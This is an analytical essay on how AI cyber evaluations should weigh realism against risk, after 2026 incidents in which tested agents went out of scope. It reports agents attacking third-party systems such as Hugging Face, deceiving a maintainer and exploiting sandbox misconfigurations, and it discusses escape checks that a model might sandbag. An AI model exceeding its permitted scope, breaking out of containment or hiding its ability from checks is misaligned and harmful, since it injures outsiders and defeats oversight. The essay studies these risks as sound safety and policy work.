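Anthropic notes that an open internet connection used to be standard in AISI's cyber testing and no longer is. AISI staff must now justify any internet access. AISI also committed to real-time monitoring and to reassessing the design of its evaluations and their environments. It had made these changes by 1 October with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body, though it described them as one phase of continuing work. In its October account of the alignment investigation, AISI (2026) said the changes rest on the principle that a test environment must prevent a model from causing harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

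Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions. Every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to these conditions, and Anthropic follows them internally. By default, the test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the credentials for that connection are kept outside the environment. The evaluator must verify both restrictions before every evaluation, a check that could have caught the open connection at Irregular.

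Partners must also have the model under test try to escape from the sandbox before the evaluation begins. They do this under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside another sandbox, and instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This partly addresses the problem of containing an agent of unknown ability, because the evaluator first measures how well the agent can escape. A model that holds back during the check could still escape later. NIST, NSA and CISA would permit such tests by AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

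Anthropic found that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When it searched records of recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a system outside the sandbox being compromised. This suggests that errors like the one at Irregular are common and usually harmless, so evaluators need another layer of defence for the cases that could cause harm.

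OpenAI announced in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover its expectations for monitoring and for stopping a run. OpenAI also promised to clarify its procedures for reporting incidents and to meet with other developers, evaluators and national AI institutes.

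Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards. According to OpenAI, Irregular was also preparing a white paper on containment and running cyber evaluations securely. The paper would fill a gap in Irregular's 2024 guide, whose list of things to consider when designing a test covers difficulty, upkeep and randomisation but not isolation. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected clients other than the three already known (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

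The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document, the most widely agreed guidance, on 23 July, two days before AISI's agents began to go out of scope. To prevent cheating, the document advises disabling internet access "where not essential". It does not cover evaluations of agents, so it did not directly address AISI's tests, although the network says its practices also apply to many agent evaluations. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had discussed unresolved problems in testing agents when they met in Seoul that month.

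CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the October document from the three US agencies as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. The guidance is voluntary and does not rule out internet access. The agencies advise evaluators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, a more cautious assumption than AISI or Irregular made before July.

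Britain is also avoiding compulsory rules for now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, which could later inform formal standards. None of this guidance carries a penalty, though an evaluator who ignores all of it may lose access to a developer's unreleased models.

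### Whether restrictions bring the understatement back

Defenders of live access can object that these restrictions also limit what a test can show. An approved list may omit a tool the agent needs, a monitor may stop a run that might have succeeded, and a ban on contacting people rules out a method that real attackers use. With enough restrictions, the test would have the same problem as a sealed one, because evaluators would be unsure whether an agent failed because it lacked the capability or because the restrictions stopped it.

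The objection has some force because limiting an agent's tools can hide its ability to break into the intended target. But it doesn't apply to forbidding attacks on third parties, which wouldn't count as solutions anyway. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions in July were not required to complete the task, so blocking them would not have removed anything the test needed.

Most cyber tasks also seem to need few outside resources. The security company NeuralTrust, summarising AISI's technical report, says that agents could have solved both July ranges without using the open internet. In one, the agent started inside the target network, and in the harder one, it had to get in first. However, an agent that could solve a range offline might still do so less often. It might succeed half the time with its usual tools and rarely without them. AISI's records could help to show how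 much a frozen store would have hindered agents. In 112 of the 122 July runs, agents had an open connection and stayed in scope, so those runs could be used to count what agents downloaded and how often a download led to progress.

Evaluators can also calculate the most that restricted access could have lowered an agent's score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 separate tasks once each, requests something the store lacks in four of them, and fails three of those four. If it requested everything it needed, the missing resources lowered its score by at most three percentage points. An evaluator could add those three points to the safety margin when deciding whether the agent is below a danger threshold.

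The calculation is less reassuring for a long attack, where one missing tool at an early step can block every run. The possible loss would then be 100 points, and the evaluator would have to supply the tool and rerun the test. The limit also applies only to the tasks in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

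Stand-ins can also overstate a model's abilities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. But a setup error had given it a head start, and the simulation had no security team. Neither problem came from restricting access, and a live connection would not have fixed them.

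Premise 3 is therefore wrong about tools and documentation, which an evaluator can copy once a failed request shows that they are needed. It is more plausible when the agent needs a decision from someone else. A log can record that an agent wrote to a stranger or applied to a bank, but the evaluator can't copy the stranger's honest reply or the bank's secret checks. Volunteers can approximate the reply, and the bank could run the checks itself on a test system if it agreed to help. Without that help, the evaluator has to report that part of the agent's ability as unmeasured.

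## Whether the information is worth the exposure

When no substitute for real-world access is adequate, an evaluator can either leave an ability unmeasured or expose outsiders to the agent. Premise 4 in the argument for real access is that the information is worth the exposure. People were already debating this in 2023, when agents were far weaker.

### The 2023 defence and the comparison with biology

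ARC's tests of GPT-4 alarmed some readers, who objected that the team had put a model of unknown ability in contact with a TaskRabbit worker who didn't know about the experiment. A member of the ARC team replied that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release it was meant to inform. The team member thought that underestimating a model was, at that stage, a much greater danger than causing an accident while testing it, and that careful evaluators could make such an accident even less likely.

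Other defenders pointed out that OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 anyway, and that its staff and some customers had already been using the model with less supervision. The researcher who relayed the agent's messages to the worker was also ready to take over if the conversation became unpleasant.

ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* makes a similar case for the team's later study of 12 tasks. It concedes that a sufficiently capable agent could disguise a harmful action so that its supervisor would approve it. The team's results strongly indicated that its agents couldn't do this. ARC Evals expected that to change as models improved, and said it would use capability tests to judge when to take more care.

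Both sides compared the tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what to prepare for. Evaluators do something similar when they remove a model's filters or fine-tune it for hacking. One critic said ARC's approach was like spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether a pandemic followed. A defender answered that ARC's test was like moving a virus from a market to a high-security laboratory, compared with how OpenAI had handled GPT-4 before the test and would handle it afterwards.

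The comparison with gain-of-function research supports elicitation more than it supports real-world access. Biologists who defend that research do it in sealed laboratories, and their case doesn't depend on letting the pathogen reach the public. Researchers in human challenge trials do infect people on purpose, but those people have volunteered. An evaluator following the same rules would elicit a model's full ability in a sealed environment and use volunteers when a test needed people.

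The comparison is too harsh on evaluators in one respect. An escaped virus copies itself, but a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, which have already copied themselves between machines in experiments.

Both fields also risk spreading dangerous methods by publishing them, which a sealed environment does not prevent. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, told ARC Evals that a description of its GPT-4 tests had inspired the project. Partly for this reason, ARC Evals removed significant details from its later report.

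### What had changed by 2026

The 2023 defence relied on close supervision, on agents too weak to get around it, and on a release that would soon expose the public to much the same model. AISI's tests in July 2026 met none of these conditions. Nobody watched the agents in real time, the agents were highly capable at hacking, and the public couldn't get the models in the form AISI tested.

AISI's admission that it had been slow to revisit an earlier judgement about internet access therefore matters. The judgement may have been right when AISI made it. But in April, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the kind of result that ARC Evals had said should prompt more care. OpenAI then disclosed the attack on Hugging Face four days before AISI's agents first went out of scope. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations two days after that disclosure. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran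 Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suspects that AISI's main regret is not having changed its methods at the same point. He calls the way evaluators had been testing "indefensible".

AISI put no restrictions on the agents' network access in the July tests, which surprised Willison more than anything else about the tests. AISI had isolated the agents only from its own systems, so the arrangement protected the institute much better than it protected the public.

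Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did in Irregular's tests, so a test run can be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. But a release can still carry more total risk than testing, because it involves far more use. If each test run were 1,000 times as dangerous as a customer's session, 100 runs would carry a hundredth of the risk of 10 million sessions. ARC's comparison may therefore still hold for many models.

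Evaluators also know least about a model when they first test it. Anthropic points out that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Its own checks missed the misconduct in the incidents, and it has since added to those checks a hacking task with no permitted solution. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team at the time, said that someone should check whether a dangerous system is safe before it gets internet access. A live test can't be that first check, so even someone who accepts premise 4 needs sealed tests to decide which agents are safe enough to test live.

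Martin thinks commentators have exaggerated the damage from the first three disclosures, and calls the real-world harm negligible and arguably zero. The harm was certainly small compared with an attack on a water supply, but real companies had to repair their systems, and AISI's agents failed only narrowly in several cases.

The people exposed had no say in this. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that at least some of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. The party that had caused the harm also held most of the evidence. A company that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords, warn its customers or ask for compensation.

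### When a live run can change a decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early case for testing models for dangerous capabilities, treats the results as a basis for decisions about training, deployment and security. By that standard, a test with real-world access is worth its risk only if the result could change one of those decisions. An evaluator can check this by writing down beforehand what the developer would do after each possible result. If the developer would do the same thing every time, the test has no value for these decisions.

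Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's best sealed tests leave a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous agent would do $500 million of harm, and holding back a harmless one would lose $100 million in benefits. The expected cost of releasing the agent is $50 million (10% of $500 million), and the expected cost of holding it back is $90 million (90% of $100 million). Without more information, the developer should release it.

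Now suppose a live run would reveal a dangerous agent 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A dangerous agent would do an average of $60 million of harm to outsiders during the run, and a harmless one would do none. If the developer holds back any agent the run reveals as dangerous, the expected cost of its decision drops to $20 million (10% × 40% × $500 million). The run itself adds $6 million of expected harm (10% × $60 million). The total is $26 million, so the run is worth its risk.

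The 10% appears in every part of this comparison, so it cancels out. As long as the developer would otherwise release the agent, the run is worth its risk when:

share of dangerous agents the run would reveal > harm done in the run ÷ harm done after release

Both harms are those a dangerous agent would cause. In the example, the right-hand side is 60 ÷ 500, or 12%. ARC's defence in 2023 was, in effect, that the ratio was tiny in its case, which was probably true. But a small ratio doesn't justify a run that would reveal almost nothing that sealed tests had missed, or one whose result the developer would ignore.

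| Situation | Expected cost of the decision without a live run | Expected cost of the decision after a live run | Expected harm from the run | Is the run worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests leave a 10% chance of danger, and the run would reveal 60% of dangerous agents | $50m | $20m | $6m | Yes |
| The same, but the run would reveal only 10% of dangerous agents | $50m | $45m | $6m | No |
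| Sealed tests have already put the chance of danger at 95% | $5m | $5m | $57m | No |
| The company will use the agent internally in the same way whatever the result | $50m | $50m | $6m | No |

In the third row, the sealed result is already alarming enough to give the developer good reason to hold the agent back, so a live run is least useful here. Even if the run found nothing, the agent would still have about an 88% chance of being dangerous, and the decision wouldn't change. The run would also expose outsiders to the greatest expected harm, almost ten times as much as in the first row, because the agent is almost certainly dangerous.

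The fourth row covers the case where internal use would do as much harm as a release. The run is then worthless because the company has already made its decision. But the run could be worthwhile if a bad result would lead the company to give its internal agents fewer permissions or watch them more closely. AISI warned after its July tests that harm may come from capable agents working in internal research settings, so the decision about how to restrict and monitor these agents can matter as much as the one about release.

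A developer might also argue that a live test adds little exposure when its staff will soon let the model use the internet anyway. Defenders of ARC's GPT-4 test made a similar point. This argument is less convincing for a cyber test, because everyday work doesn't usually involve telling an agent with its filters switched off to attack a network.

The developer in the example could only release the agent or hold it back, but real developers can also add safeguards. Suppose that, for $15 million, the developer could prevent 90% of the harm a dangerous agent would do after release. Its expected cost would be $20 million, including $5 million for the remaining harm. That is less than the $26 million for the live run, and it involves no outsiders in an experiment. Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it activated stricter safeguards against biological misuse even though the available tests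 had left a lot of uncertainty. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was largely justified.

Making a live run safer can also make it worth doing. If monitoring reduced the harm from a dangerous agent during the run from $60 million to $5 million, the run would be worthwhile if it revealed more than 1% of the dangerous agents that sealed tests had missed. Evaluators who want live access therefore have a good reason to build the monitoring first. A run can also be worth more than the table shows if it reveals a gap in the sealed tests that evaluators then fix, because they can use the improved tests on every later model.

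In practice, nobody knows these numbers. The harm an agent might do during a run depends on its abilities and propensities, which the evaluator doesn't yet know. An average can also hide a small chance of a disaster. The example is still useful because it shows which estimates an evaluator would have to defend.

Adding up the harm also ignores who bears it. In the first row, the developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a better release decision, while strangers bear the $6 million of expected harm. The public may benefit too, since a dangerous release would also hurt people who had never used the product. But a maintainer who has to deal with an agent's lies gets no share of that benefit and never agreed to the exchange. If developers had to compensate the people their tests harmed, they would at least have to count those losses when deciding whether to run a test.

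### Consent and the law

Under hacking laws, liability generally depends on whether the person had permission. The university in the ARTEMIS study could authorise an attack on its own network, but no evaluator could have authorised its agents to enter the companies they broke into in 2026. Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences when an agent breaks in without being told to.

Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not consider a charge under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thought that only the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known what its agents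 might do. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the published accounts of OpenAI's incident would read like a confession if they described the agents as employees.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company might be liable for recklessness if it switches off a capable model's safeguards but leaves it with a connection to outside networks. They cite a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. However, under the provision they rely on, a prosecutor would have to prove intentional access to a computer as well as reckless damage. Morris had released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its models.

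In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) found former federal officials divided. Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to a company. Michael Zweiback said the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude most evaluators.

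In August, a US appeals court found that customers who sent Perplexity's shopping agent to Amazon had accessed the site and Perplexity had not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the court urged caution about extending a criminal hacking law to new technology. If courts applied this reasoning to tests, responsibility might move from the model's developer to the evaluator that set the task. The cases differ, though, because Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, while no evaluator wanted its agent to attack a stranger.

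Civil claims don't always require proof of intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits would most likely allege negligence, meaning a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, which weakens the defence that an agent's behaviour was unprecedented.

When an agent breaks a platform's terms of service, Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim. GitHub has confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's tests violated its terms. GitHub may therefore have a contract claim, but the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive does not, because the maintainer had no contract with AISI.

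British law has a similar difficulty with intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then causes harm. The government plans to reform the act, and Computer Weekly reports calls for a legal defence for good-faith security work. Such a defence might help evaluators who probe systems carefully, but it is less clear that it would or should cover an agent that invents identities to deceive a volunteer.

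Martin proposes that whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does, much as parents answer for small children. By that rule, AISI was responsible for its July tests even though other organisations had built the models, and AISI accepted responsibility. The rule is harder to apply to Irregular's tests, where Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to prevent another accident, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the victims.

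Although the law remains unclear, on 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. The request covers sealed tests as well as connected ones. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept releasing models, outsiders would avoid the risk from the tests but would be exposed to models that nobody had properly checked.

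California sued OpenAI in November. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosing only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI already faced another lawsuit over its agents' attacks in September, when Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

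### Answers to Anthropic's call for a discussion

In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, but the responses have mostly been proposals for reducing the risk. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access. Martin would forbid any test that nobody is monitoring or able to stop. For agents in general, the NCSC advises limiting their access, monitoring them and keeping the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

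These proposals would make live tests safer, but they don't set a standard for how much an evaluator would have to learn from one to justify the remaining danger. An evaluator could meet all of Martin's conditions and still run a test whose result would change nothing.

Cohen and colleagues advise that, before reducing any safeguards, companies record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the test. They intend this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness, but it could also state which decision the test is meant to inform, which results would change that decision, and why a sealed test couldn't provide those results. An evaluator who couldn't supply this information would have no good reason to expose anyone to the test's risks.
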